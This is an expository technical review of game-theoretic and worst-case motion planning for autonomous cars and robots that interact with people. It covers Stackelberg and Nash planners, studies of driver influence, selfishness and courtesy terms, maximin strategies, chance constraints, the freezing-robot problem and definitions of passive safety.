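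Other planners compute Nash equilibria, in which neither side leads. If the dynamics are linear and the objectives quadratic, known equations give the equilibrium quickly. Traffic doesn't meet these conditions, so an iterative solver starts with a guess at both players' plans and approximates the game near that guess as a linear-quadratic one. It solves this simpler game, uses the solution as its next guess, and repeats until the plans no longer change.

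A designer also has to decide what the players can react to. In an *open-loop* game, each player fixes a whole plan using only the starting state. In a *feedback* game, each player has a strategy that gives an action for every state. Suppose the robot is considering edging forward one second from now to see if the driver slows down. In the open-loop Nash game, the robot sees no benefit in this because the driver's plan is already fixed. In the feedback game, it does see a benefit because edging forward changes the state, and the driver's action depends on the state.

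Many planners solve an open-loop game, take one step and solve it again. In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't generally reach the feedback equilibrium, even though each new solution starts from the current state. The two can differ substantially even in linear-quadratic games. Their method keeps the open-loop solver but adjusts how far ahead it plans and how it scores the final state. They prove a limit on how far the resulting path can stray from the feedback one, though only for games without hard limits on states or actions. They extend the method to hard limits, which any real car has, but without that proof.

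### Cars that make room for themselves

Sadigh and colleagues tested the nested planner on people in 2016, and the dissertation describes the study in detail. Ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience, drove in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. In the control condition, the robot's reward resembled the learned human one, so it tried to avoid collisions and keep up its speed. In the experimental condition, the designers added a term that rewarded the robot for having a chosen effect on the driver. To slow the driver down, for instance, they penalized the robot by the square of the driver's speed.

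| Effect that the robot sought | What the robot did | Result, compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Shift in the intended direction: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

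The robot had clear effects on the ten drivers, even though it used a model of someone else's driving. Their responses didn't match the simulated driver's exactly, but they went in the same direction. The 160 and 227 seem to count trials, not people, so the p-values probably overstate how well the results from ten drivers generalize to others.

The study also compared a robot that was trying to influence people with one that wasn't. The comparison is good evidence that a car can influence drivers, but it doesn't establish that the car will reach its destination sooner. Sadigh and colleagues did report in 2018 that a robot planning this way was more efficient than one treating the person as a moving obstacle.

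The 2018 paper also deals with the fact that drivers differ. Its robot keeps a list of possible driver types with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every action it observes:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × P(observed action | that type)

The robot also earns a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, so it will sometimes act just to see how the driver responds. As an invented example, suppose the robot thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that 90 percent of attentive drivers but only 20 percent of distracted ones would brake if it nudged towards their lane. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" rises from 50 to 82 percent. If the robot had stayed in its own lane, both types would have driven on and it would have learned nothing.

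In simulations, this bonus led the robot to inch into junctions and nudge towards other lanes without anyone programming it to. Sadigh and colleagues found that such active probing identified drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation. However, their simulated distracted driver was a guess, made by reducing the weight on collision avoidance in the learned objective. That describes someone who minds crashing less, while real distracted drivers mostly haven't noticed the other car.

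### Looking five seconds ahead

A driver can't know what a robot will do several seconds from now, so the nested planner has to keep its plans short. To plan further ahead, Fisac and colleagues used a game in which the driver sees the robot's current action but not its future ones. The adversary has the same information in the usual calculation of the unsafe set.

The upper, "strategic" level of their planner covers five seconds in ten steps. It works backwards from the end, as reachability does, but keeps a separate value function for each player. The robot's is

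V_R(x, now) = max over r of the average over h of [ reward now + V_R(next state, next step) ]

This recursion averages over h using the noisily rational probabilities, where the worst-case recursion takes a minimum over h. Those probabilities depend on the driver's own value function.

Two cars need eight state variables, too many for a grid. Fisac and colleagues cut these to three for a straight highway: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the robot's sideways position. That gives a grid of about 74,000 points. A fourth variable lets the human change lanes too, and a coarser grid keeps the total to about 227,000 points. A lower, "tactical" level plans the next half second with detailed vehicle dynamics, and adds V_R for the state at the end of that half second. This steers the car towards positions from which the longer game should go well.

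Simulations on a two-lane highway compared this full planner with its tactical level alone. In an easy merge, both got in ahead of the human car, but the full planner was faster. When the robot started behind the human in the next lane, the tactical planner overtook but never merged, while the full planner did both. When the robot started behind the human in the same lane, the tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The full planner passed, reaching 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed.

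Looking further ahead doesn't fully explain the difference. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started it from several different initial plans. This made it too slow for real-time use, and it still failed to overtake. Behind a car doing a steady 24 m/s, it kept predicting that the driver would speed up out of the way, and the autonomous car had to brake abruptly.

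When Fisac and colleagues tested adding the dh*/dr term to the tactical level, the robot in the harder merge cut across before it had finished overtaking, and the cars collided. The robot was relying on the other driver to know its plan and make room in advance.

Their planner was also sensitive to β. It overtook when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3, as expected from the merge calculation. All these tests used simulated drivers, so they help explain how the planners differ but provide no evidence about real people.

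### More players

Fisac and colleagues considered only two vehicles because computation grows exponentially with the number of players. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* that pairwise games are still the most popular approach. A robot that considers each neighbour separately can waste time, for example by yielding to a car that is itself stuck behind a cyclist. Liu and colleagues' robot instead uses a graph of who interacts with whom, including pedestrians and cyclists, to select a limited number of players. An improved version splits the game into smaller ones. They report that, in simulations of a junction, their approach led to less unnecessary waiting than pairwise games and needed less computation than including everyone as a player.

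Lin and Tian survey recent work of this kind and report that it increasingly combines games with machine learning. They also list ways to relax the assumption that everyone's objective is known. In a *Bayesian game*, drivers have hidden types and the robot plans using probabilities over them, much as Sadigh's probing car does. In *level-k* models, each driver reasons only a fixed number of steps about what the other will do, which may be closer to how people reason than an equilibrium is.

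### Does the robot just push people aside?

In the merge, a robot that leads always goes first. The human gets a payoff of 1 every time, because the alternative is a crash. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the results of such planning as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. The human drivers might describe them less favorably. When Fisac and colleagues allowed for lane changes by the human, their robot first drove up close behind the other car to pressure its driver into moving over.

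Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game doesn't make a car aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective the designer gives it. This seems correct but incomplete. Their robot's objective included a target speed above the human's and a preference for being in front, so its tailgating is unsurprising. Sadigh's car at the junction was rewarded for letting the human cross first, and it used its influence to give way.

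A designer could therefore add a courtesy term, such as the penalty Fisac and colleagues suggest for making other cars manoeuvre abruptly. In the merge, the robot leaves the human 2 worse off by going first than by yielding. If the robot subtracts c times that loss from its own payoff, going first is worth 3 − 2c and yielding is still worth 1, so the robot yields once c is above 1.

A related approach gives the robot a joint reward. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, have it plan for both cars at once to maximise

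R_J = α · R_R + (1 − α) · R_H

where α is a "selfishness factor". At α = 1 the robot cares only about itself, and at α = 0 only about the human. They argue that Sadigh's nested planner amounts to the α = 1 case in their task, because its modelled driver accepts the robot's plan as fixed and merely avoids a collision.

In their lane-swap task, two cars start side by side, and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends, after 100 or 200 metres. The robot searches six seconds ahead over five possible actions for each car. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Each did 18 trials with a keyboard and a view from above, without being told that the other car was autonomous.

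| α | Human failed to reach lane | Robot failed to reach lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

People merged significantly faster when α was 0.6 than when it was 1 (p < 0.05), and the robot did at least as well. Bansal and colleagues suggest that even a selfish robot benefits from α = 0.6 because it then predicts people better. With α = 1, the robot's joint plan has the human driving solely for the robot's benefit, which people don't do.

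The failure rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the percentages imply that the robot failed only once in about 47 trials at α = 0.6 and four times in about 60 at α = 1. The merge times are more convincing, but they also come from a simple simulation in which nobody could be hurt.

At α = 0, the robot had no preference between lanes and steered almost at random. Participants rated it the least considerate, although it was the only version designed to serve only their interests. Among the other versions, they rated the less selfish robots more considerate. Their safety ratings showed no clear trend.

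Social value orientation, a measure from psychology that Schwarting and others applied to driving in 2019, uses an angle to express the same trade-off. A person with angle θ weights their own reward by cos θ and the other person's by sin θ, so 0° is purely selfish and 45° weighs both equally. An α of 0.6 corresponds to about 34°. The angle is most useful for prediction, because a robot can estimate it separately for each driver instead of assuming that everyone is equally selfish. Schwarting (2021), in *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, pursues the broader aim of building robots that predict people's intentions and implicitly communicate their own.

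Joint rewards work well in the lane swap because both cars can gain from coordinating who accelerates and who drops back. They help less in the merge, where the payoffs without a crash always total 4. At α = 0.5 the robot is indifferent between going first, going second and both cars yielding, and at any other value it favours one of the drivers. A courtesy term has the same limitation because a weight of c is equivalent to α = 1/(1 + c). Someone still has to decide how much the robot should value other people's time, and a robot that values it highly can still crash if it goes and the driver doesn't yield as predicted.

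## What happens to safety when the person does not play the predicted equilibrium?

In one equilibrium of the merge, the robot goes and the human yields. If the human went too, their payoff would fall by 11, from 1 to −10, and this loss makes the outcome an equilibrium. The robot would lose 13, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't limit how large the robot's loss can be.

In a zero-sum game, any payoff the human loses by leaving the equilibrium goes to the robot, so playing its equilibrium strategy guarantees the robot at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the human does. In a general-sum game, the human's mistake can hurt both the human and the robot.

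The robot therefore needs a reliable prediction of whether the driver will yield. With the table's payoffs, going has a higher average payoff than the 1 the robot could guarantee itself only if the driver fails to yield in fewer than about 15 percent of merges. With a crash penalty of 10,000, that threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000 merges.

### A safer strategy with the same payoff

Equilibrium play can be less secure even when it offers no higher payoff, which removes one reason a designer might have for accepting the risk. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) gives a small game that is strategically equivalent to one in Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). The row player's payoff is listed first.

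| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players randomize. Row plays A three quarters of the time, Column plays A half the time, and their average payoffs are 3 and 4. If Column always plays B instead, Row's equilibrium strategy averages only ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2. Row's maximin strategy, which is to play A and B equally often, averages 3 whatever Column does, the same as Row's equilibrium payoff.

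Column also has no reason to avoid hurting Row. Against Row's equilibrium strategy, A and B both give Column a payoff of 4, so Column loses nothing by switching to B.

According to Ismail, Harsanyi held that players should use their maximin strategies in such games, while Aumann and Maschler didn't know what to recommend but preferred maximin. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) quotes a firmer statement by Aumann from 1985, that it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies.

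Ismail's own example shows that the case for maximin is fragile. He adds a third option for both players, which we can call "quit". Quitting always gives a player 0, and playing A or B against someone who quits gives slightly less than 0. Row can now secure at most 0, by quitting. The old equilibrium survives, because Column would give up a payoff of 4 by quitting. A maximin player thus forgoes 3 to guard against a move the other player has no reason to make. Engineers face the same issue when they set the bound on human actions, since permitting one more action can remove most of what the robot can secure.

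In the merge, unlike in Aumann and Maschler's game, the robot cannot guarantee its payoff in the equilibrium where both players choose randomly. Its expected payoff in that equilibrium is 1.92, but its maximin strategy, which is to yield, secures only 1. Tennenholtz (2011) proves in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that in two-by-two games without ties or dominated choices, a maximin strategy that involves random choice always secures the player's payoff in some Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply here because yielding involves no random choice. If the robot plays its equilibrium strategy instead, it secures only 1/12, its average payoff against a driver who always goes.

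These results concern average payoffs, so they do not rule out collisions. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its side when it meets a pedestrian head-on in the corridor, it secures an average payoff of ½ whatever the pedestrian does, but it also collides half the time.

### Misjudging the driver

A robot that plays maximin needs to know only its own payoffs, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, so it can't go wrong by misjudging the driver's objective, whereas a robot that plays an equilibrium can. In the merge table, only a large error matters, because a driver who sees the robot go will yield as long as a crash is worse for them than going second. On a real road, people adjust their responses gradually, so smaller errors matter too.

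The invented driver from the previous section wants to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the robot's speed. Suppose the robot assumes the driver gives both aims equal weight. If it merges 20 m ahead at 20 m/s, it expects the driver to slow to 25 m/s, which would close the gap in 4 seconds. If the driver instead cares four times as much about their own speed as about matching the robot's, they will slow only to 28 m/s and close the gap in 2.5 seconds. (Both times ignore how long the driver takes to slow down.) The robot correctly predicts that the driver will brake, but it has much less time than it planned for.

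An accurate model of the driver's objective doesn't help if the driver is looking elsewhere. They can't respond to a robot they haven't seen, so they keep going and the robot gets −10. If this happens in one merge out of a hundred, a robot that goes first still averages 2.87 with the table's crash penalty, but about −97 with a penalty of 10,000.

The robot may also be wrong about whether the driver is reacting to it. If it solves an open-loop game, it treats the driver's planned path as fixed and may start to move over when that path leaves a gap. An attentive driver, playing a feedback strategy, may then speed up to close the gap. The robot replans around the smaller gap but still treats the driver's plan as fixed, so it can make the same mistake at every step. Varga and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between two computed paths under this kind of mismatch, but a real driver may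 follow neither path.

The reverse error is probably more dangerous. A robot with a feedback model may edge forward because it predicts that the driver will brake, when the driver has already settled on a plan and isn't watching.

### Two equilibria, one road

If the robot and the driver each expect the other to yield, both go. Each is playing its part in a different equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that mixing strategies from different equilibria can leave players below their security levels. Here both get −10, although each could have secured 1. If each instead expects the other to go, both yield and get 2.

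Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied this problem in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), using simulated robots and people crossing an open space. With two players, they found two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in who goes first. Whoever goes first has a slightly lower cost, so neither equilibrium is better for both players. With three players, they found eight kinds. In two of these, everyone circles clockwise or everyone circles anticlockwise. In the other six, the players cross one at a time, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

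In one approach, the robot tries to work out which equilibrium the people have chosen and then plays its own part in it. It finds candidate equilibria by solving the game from 50 randomly chosen sets of starting strategies. At every step it compares each candidate's prediction with where everyone actually went, gives more weight to the candidates that predicted well, and acts on the one with the most weight.

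Peters and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each test. When the robot watched three players without taking part, this method predicted their paths better than a randomly chosen equilibrium did. Both methods were given every player's starting point and destination. The improvement came midway through the ten-second forecast, when the players settle who goes first. When the robot took part, aligning with the others reduced every player's cost, in groups of three and of five. The planner ran in real time after the first step with three players, but with five it took an average of 3.2 seconds to plan each 0.1-second step on a single processor thread.

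The simulated people made the task easier than it would be on a road, because they were solving the same game as the robot and had always agreed on an equilibrium among themselves. The comparison robot was also easy to beat, since it chose an equilibrium at random and never reconsidered. The results are costs that combine a penalty for closeness to another player with other penalties, so they don't establish how many collisions the method would prevent.

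The method also needs time to work. At the start of a merge, a driver's steady speed is consistent with both equilibria. If the driver is waiting to see what the robot does, the robot can learn little from the driver's behavior, and both may slow down.

### Who is leading?

A robot that plans as the leader in a Stackelberg game also depends on the driver to follow. If the driver expects to lead too, both commit to going and the cars crash.

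Even an outside observer can find it hard to tell who leads. Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, describe a car that comes up close behind another. The driver in front may speed up or give way out of caution, in which case the car behind is leading. But the driver in front may slow down, relying on the driver behind not to risk a collision. Who leads depends on how much risk and discomfort each driver will tolerate.

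Khan and Fridovich-Keil's leadership filter solves the game with each car in turn as leader and compares the predicted motion with what the cars do. In simulated overtaking, it first favours the car in front as leader, then shifts towards the car that is passing. They report that its conclusions in simulated driving match right-of-way conventions. This is encouraging, but the test is not demanding, since a program that simply applied those conventions would also pass. The filter considers only the hypotheses that one car leads or that the other does, so it cannot represent the most dangerous case, in which both are trying to lead.

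Even a robot that really is the leader may not get the leader's payoff. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) considers followers who must infer the leader's strategy from past encounters. A leader whose best strategy is random may earn less with these followers than with ones who know the strategy, so the paper favours less random strategies. In the merge, a driver should yield if the robot goes more than 1/12 of the time. If the robot goes 10 percent of the time, a driver who has watched ten merges has a 35 percent chance of never having seen it go, and might reasonably conclude that it always yields.

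### When one side stops helping

In some tasks the person and the robot have to keep something under control together. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, use a minimal example:

x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t)

Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a table with tilt x. The tilt grows by 5 percent per step unless they apply corrections, u₁ and u₂. Each player's cost is the sum of the squares of their own corrections, plus a penalty on the final tilt.

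Without control, the tilt grows by 5 percent per step. In the Nash equilibrium, the person and the robot together remove about 7 percent of the tilt per step for most of the task, so it shrinks by about 2 percent. If they share this work equally and the person stops, the robot removes only 3.5 percent, and the tilt grows by about 1.5 percent per step. After 50 steps, the tilt is more than twice its original size, whereas in equilibrium it would have shrunk to about 36 percent of its original size.

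The tilt grows whenever the person does less than about 43 percent of their share, even if they don't stop completely. If they do 90 percent, the factor is 0.9835 and the tilt still shrinks, though more slowly.

A robot carrying the table alone, with the same kind of cost and a long task, would do best to multiply the tilt by 1/1.05, or about 0.95, at each step. Two players in equilibrium correct the tilt more slowly than this because each saves effort by leaving part of the work to the other. The robot could protect itself by planning as if it were alone, but its corrections would have to be almost three times as large, and some of that effort would be wasted if the person did help.

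### A collision constraint that both must keep

So far, a collision has carried a large penalty that players weigh against their other objectives. Many planners instead impose a constraint, such as a minimum distance that no plan may violate. Whether this is safer in a game depends on which players have to satisfy the constraint.

If both players must keep a minimum distance, the solution is a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can reduce their own cost by changing their plan alone without breaking that constraint. The person's predicted plan is therefore their lowest-cost plan that keeps the minimum distance, given the robot's plan. If the robot leaves too little room, the model predicts that the person will adjust to keep that distance.

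Suppose a person and a robot are walking straight at each other and must pass with at least 1 m between their paths. The person steps aside by a metres and the robot by b metres, so a + b ≥ 1. The person wants to minimize a², and the robot b². If the robot moves 0.3 m, the person's best response is to move 0.7 m, and if the person moves 0.7 m, the robot's best response is to move 0.3 m. This is an equilibrium, but so is every other split that adds up to 1 m, including the one in which the person does all the moving.

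The usual way to pick an equilibrium uses *Lagrange multipliers*. A player's multiplier measures how quickly their cost would fall if the constraint were loosened. Here it is 2a for the person and 2b for the robot. In a *normalized* equilibrium the two multipliers are equal, so the person and the robot each move 0.5 m.

Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, let the multipliers differ. They divide a common multiplier σ using a responsibility coefficient (ρ here, to keep it apart from the selfishness factor α):

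person's multiplier = ρσ, robot's multiplier = (1 − ρ)σ

In the passing example, the person's share of the 1 m is then exactly ρ. The effect on safety is clearest if the person doesn't step aside at all and the robot doesn't correct its plan in time.

| ρ | Person should move | Robot moves | Clearance if the person doesn't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.05 | 0.05 m | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |

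Pustilnik and Borrelli simulated a person and a robot carrying a 3 m load together. With ρ at 0.05, the person walked straight to their destination while the robot took a longer path around them. At 0.5, they shared the effort more equally. With an obstacle in the way, the equal-multiplier solution gave the person a complicated path that Pustilnik and Borrelli thought nobody could follow reliably in real time. A plan that people can't carry out is a poor prediction of what they will do, which is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to shift the burden to the robot.

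The burden can shift to the robot only if the robot is physically able to take it on. The simulated robot could move at twice the person's speed and accelerate at up to 25 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. In the tests with and without the obstacle, the simulated person also followed the solution of the same game. To help the solver cope with unsynchronized movement and noisy measurements, the planner can relax the required distance between the two carriers, with a penalty to the robot, so even that constraint isn't strictly hard.

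With a small ρ, the robot relies less on the person to avoid a collision, but it still relies on them to pursue the objective in the model, so the game is not equivalent to the worst-case model. In the passing example, a person who steps 0.3 m in the same direction as the robot reduces the clearance from 0.95 m to 0.65 m, and no value of ρ accounts for that step.

### Weaker assurances

A general-sum planner can offer some assurance without guarding against every permitted action, for example by checking how much the person would lose by taking an action that harms the robot. In the merge, a driver who goes in front of a committed robot gives up 11, whereas in Aumann and Maschler's game Column could hurt Row without losing anything. Khan and Fridovich-Keil's definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium covers the second case, because when several responses are equally good for the follower, the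 leader plans for the one that is worst for the leader. A designer could also cover responses that are slightly worse for the follower. This protects against small errors about what people want, but not against inattention, since a distracted driver isn't comparing payoffs.

Tennenholtz proposes a different standard, the *C-competitive safety strategy*, which guarantees a player at least 1/C of what they would get in a Nash equilibrium. He shows that when many users choose between communication lines, a user can secure 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff without relying on anyone else's rationality. This standard suits the merge poorly because the ratio is informative only when zero has a natural meaning, as it does for network speed. Yielding guarantees the robot a third of its payoff in its favourite equilibrium, but adding 10 to all its payoffs raises that fraction to 11/13 without changing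 the game.

The more common approach in robotics is a *chance constraint*, which allows a plan only if the predicted probability of a collision is below some limit δ:

P(collision) ≤ δ

The probability comes from the robot's model of the person, so the assurance is only as reliable as that model. With the noisily rational driver from the previous section, the chance of a crash when the robot goes is 1/(1 + exp(11β)). If δ is 1 percent, the robot may go when β is above about 0.42 and must yield otherwise. At β = 1, the predicted chance is about 1 in 60,000, far below the limit. But if one driver in a hundred isn't looking and keeps going, the true chance is at least 1 percent at any β, which at β = 1 is about 600 times what the robot calculated.

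## When does planning for the worst case fail?

The worst-case model accounts for a distracted driver who drives straight on, because that action is within the bound and the robot leaves room for it. But the robot also leaves the same room for attentive drivers, and for everyone nearby at once.

### No way through the crowd

The corridor robot has to be able to stop before anyone reaches it. A person can walk 0.16 m during the robot's 0.1 s reaction time, so the robot can't move if someone is closer than that. With a gap of 0.3 m, it can go no faster than about 0.15 m/s. In a dense crowd somebody is nearly always within 0.3 m, so the robot creeps or stands still.

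Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a paper on guide robots for blind people, calls it an ongoing challenge.

One reason worst-case planning fails is that uncertainty about where people will go grows over time. Someone who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 m² after 1.6 seconds. A robot that must avoid every place a person could reach soon has nowhere to go and freezes, even with only a few people around. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, point out that this kind of planning ignores the robot's ability to watch the person and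 react. The unsafe set accounts for those reactions, so it excludes much less space. Designers can therefore prevent some of this freezing while still planning for the worst case.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies another cause of freezing that better prediction doesn't remove, the lack of any model of cooperation. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk would freeze if the gaps between those paths were all narrower than the robot. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Patel present this argument in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, but also warn that assuming everyone will give way would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. They prefer to model the robot as one more member of the crowd, with everyone adjusting to everyone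 else.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a robot completed 488 runs across six metres of floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Below, an "unsafe" run is one the operator had to stop for this reason.

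| How the robot was controlled | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicting each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Modelling cooperation | 28% of 89 |
| Modelling cooperation and likely destinations | 19% of 108 |
| Remote control by a person | 0 of 85 |
| Reactive planner, designed always to be safe | None |

The planner without cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, partly because it faced denser crowds. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities, it would have been unsafe in about 32 percent of runs, based on the published counts for each density level. That is still about half the rate of the planner without cooperation.

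However, neither of these was a worst-case planner, though the reactive one came closer. The planner without cooperation used probabilities, and it often got into trouble by creeping along the walls, where its movements weren't precise enough. The reactive planner predicted people's positions half a second ahead, the time the robot took to stop, and rejected any speed with too high a probability of collision. It was never unsafe, but it moved extremely slowly when a run began at a density above 0.55 people per square metre, and in denser crowds it stopped altogether. The best cooperative planner was nearly as quick as a human operator at most densities.

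The figure of 0.55 probably doesn't apply to worst-case planning in general, because the reactive planner could only drive straight towards its goal. A robot that could steer around people might have got further. *Frozone* (2020), for example, predicts where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers it away from that area. It aims to reduce freezing at densities up to one person per square metre without assuming that anyone will cooperate, but according to the paper, freezing is difficult to avoid completely beyond a certain density.

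It is hard to tell how far later methods have solved the problem. According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot at densities it didn't encounter during development.

### Getting more out of the safe actions

With only one other vehicle, a designer can recover much of the lost progress without weakening the guarantee. Instead of substituting the single best escape action, as the usual safety filter does, Leung and colleagues let the planner choose any action r that satisfies

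min over h of p · f(x, r, h) ≥ 0

where p is again the gradient of V. This means that V won't fall, whatever the human does within the bound. At the edge of the unsafe set in the corridor, only full braking satisfies the condition. A car that can both steer and brake may have several options, and the planner can take the one closest to what it wanted to do.

Leung and colleagues tested this method on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car. They report that it avoided collisions even when the other car drove carelessly or tried to hit it. It was also smoother than a filter that switched to the escape action, and about as safe. This is good evidence that guarding against a hostile driver doesn't always require timid driving, but a test track with two cars has far more free space than a cafeteria.

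Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, asks whether avoiding a fallen cyclist 99.9 percent of the time would be enough if a car could do so only by always stopping and waiting. Hu proposes keeping the worst-case filter but giving the planner predictions of how people may behave, so that it can avoid situations in which the filter would have to intervene. For instance, a robot might change lanes early if it predicts that a driver ahead will merge. If the prediction is wrong, the robot loses time, but the filter still protects it. This safety guarantee applies only under the operating conditions the designer specified.

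### When every state is unsafe

In some encounters, a filter has no safe action to choose. Suppose any contact counts as a failure, even if the robot is standing still, and a person who can walk at 1.6 m/s is chasing a robot with a top speed of 1.0 m/s. Even if the robot is already retreating at full speed, the gap closes at 0.6 m/s. A calculation that covers 10 seconds marks every gap up to 6 m as unsafe, and one that covers a minute marks every gap up to 36 m. With no time limit, every state is unsafe, so the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing, because it requires the robot to start in a safe state.

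On open ground, this doesn't happen if the robot is at least as fast as the person and can manoeuvre as well. For their two cars, Leung and colleagues explain that the unsafe set stays limited in size because a human who starts far enough away can never catch up. If the human car has the advantage, the set may grow without limit, and designers can offer a guarantee only for a fixed period. Walls make the robot's position worse, because even a slow walker will eventually reach a fast robot in a dead-end corridor.

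Leung and colleagues gave the human car the same power, steering and friction limits as the robot car, partly so that the calculation would settle on a finite set. They acknowledge this is a strong assumption because real cars have different engines. If the other driver has a faster car, the set doesn't protect against everything that driver can do.

### Collisions that don't count

Designers of slow robots usually deal with this problem by redefining failure. Under *passive safety*, the robot must never touch anyone while moving, but a collision is acceptable if the robot has already stopped. The corridor example used this definition, so its robot could have a useful guarantee despite being slower than the person.

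Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove passive safety for a broad class of controllers with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their controller may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, ε the longest time between its decisions, and V the obstacle's maximum speed. The first two terms generalize the corridor's v²/4 + 0.8v. The rest accounts for movement before the next decision and for braking off any speed the robot gains in that time. With the corridor's numbers and no acceleration, the formula again gives 1.31 m. If the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs 1.45 m.

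Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, verified a different controller for the same property and ran it on a physical robot. Lo, Alkoby and Stone, in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, use a looser definition that lets the robot come close to people if it stays below a critical speed. Their planner can therefore reserve worst-case predictions for the most important moments. They report no collisions in simulations with several kinds of pedestrian.

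These definitions make a guarantee possible by changing what is guaranteed. A robot can satisfy passive safety by rolling onto a cycle path and stopping five metres in front of a cyclist. If the cyclist is riding at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², they need about 9.2 m to stop. Unless they swerve, they will hit the robot, but the collision doesn't count as a violation because the robot is stationary. Mitsch and colleagues note that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze".

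They therefore also prove *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, at least 9.2 m in the cyclist's case. The proof assumes a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking power for the cyclist. It also counts the robot as safe if the cyclist has room to stop but doesn't try to, so avoiding the collision depends on the cyclist's cooperation. Relying on that seems reasonable, since cyclists don't want to crash, but it is the kind of assumption about motives that the worst-case model was supposed to avoid.

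Passive safety suits a delivery robot in a lobby, where being stationary is nearly harmless, but it is a poor definition of safety for a car on a motorway. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* therefore lets designers choose a different backup action, such as pulling over to the right-most lane. It also defines safety "modulo fault", meaning that collisions that aren't the robot's fault don't count against it.

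Its experiments show that a robot can satisfy such a definition without having the fewest dangerous encounters. When people steered a simulated car by keyboard, an aggressive robot without the shield was often unsafe. Adding the shield made it much safer, but an ordinary planner without the shield's guarantee was somewhat safer still. The shielded robot aimed to reach its goal quickly and relied on the shield to intervene, whereas the ordinary planner considered safety when choosing its actions.

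### People who exceed the bound

Every proof so far assumes a limit on what people can do. Mitsch and colleagues allow an obstacle to move in any direction and change course freely, but never to exceed a speed V. They note that formal verification can't show whether a model is realistic.

If the corridor robot starts braking at 1.31 m, as its filter requires, but the person is running at 3 m/s, they collide about a third of a second later, with the robot still moving at 0.52 m/s. The filter's calculation doesn't indicate a problem until the robot notices that the person is running. The value function is still positive just before braking begins because it measures the margin against someone who walks at no more than 1.6 m/s.

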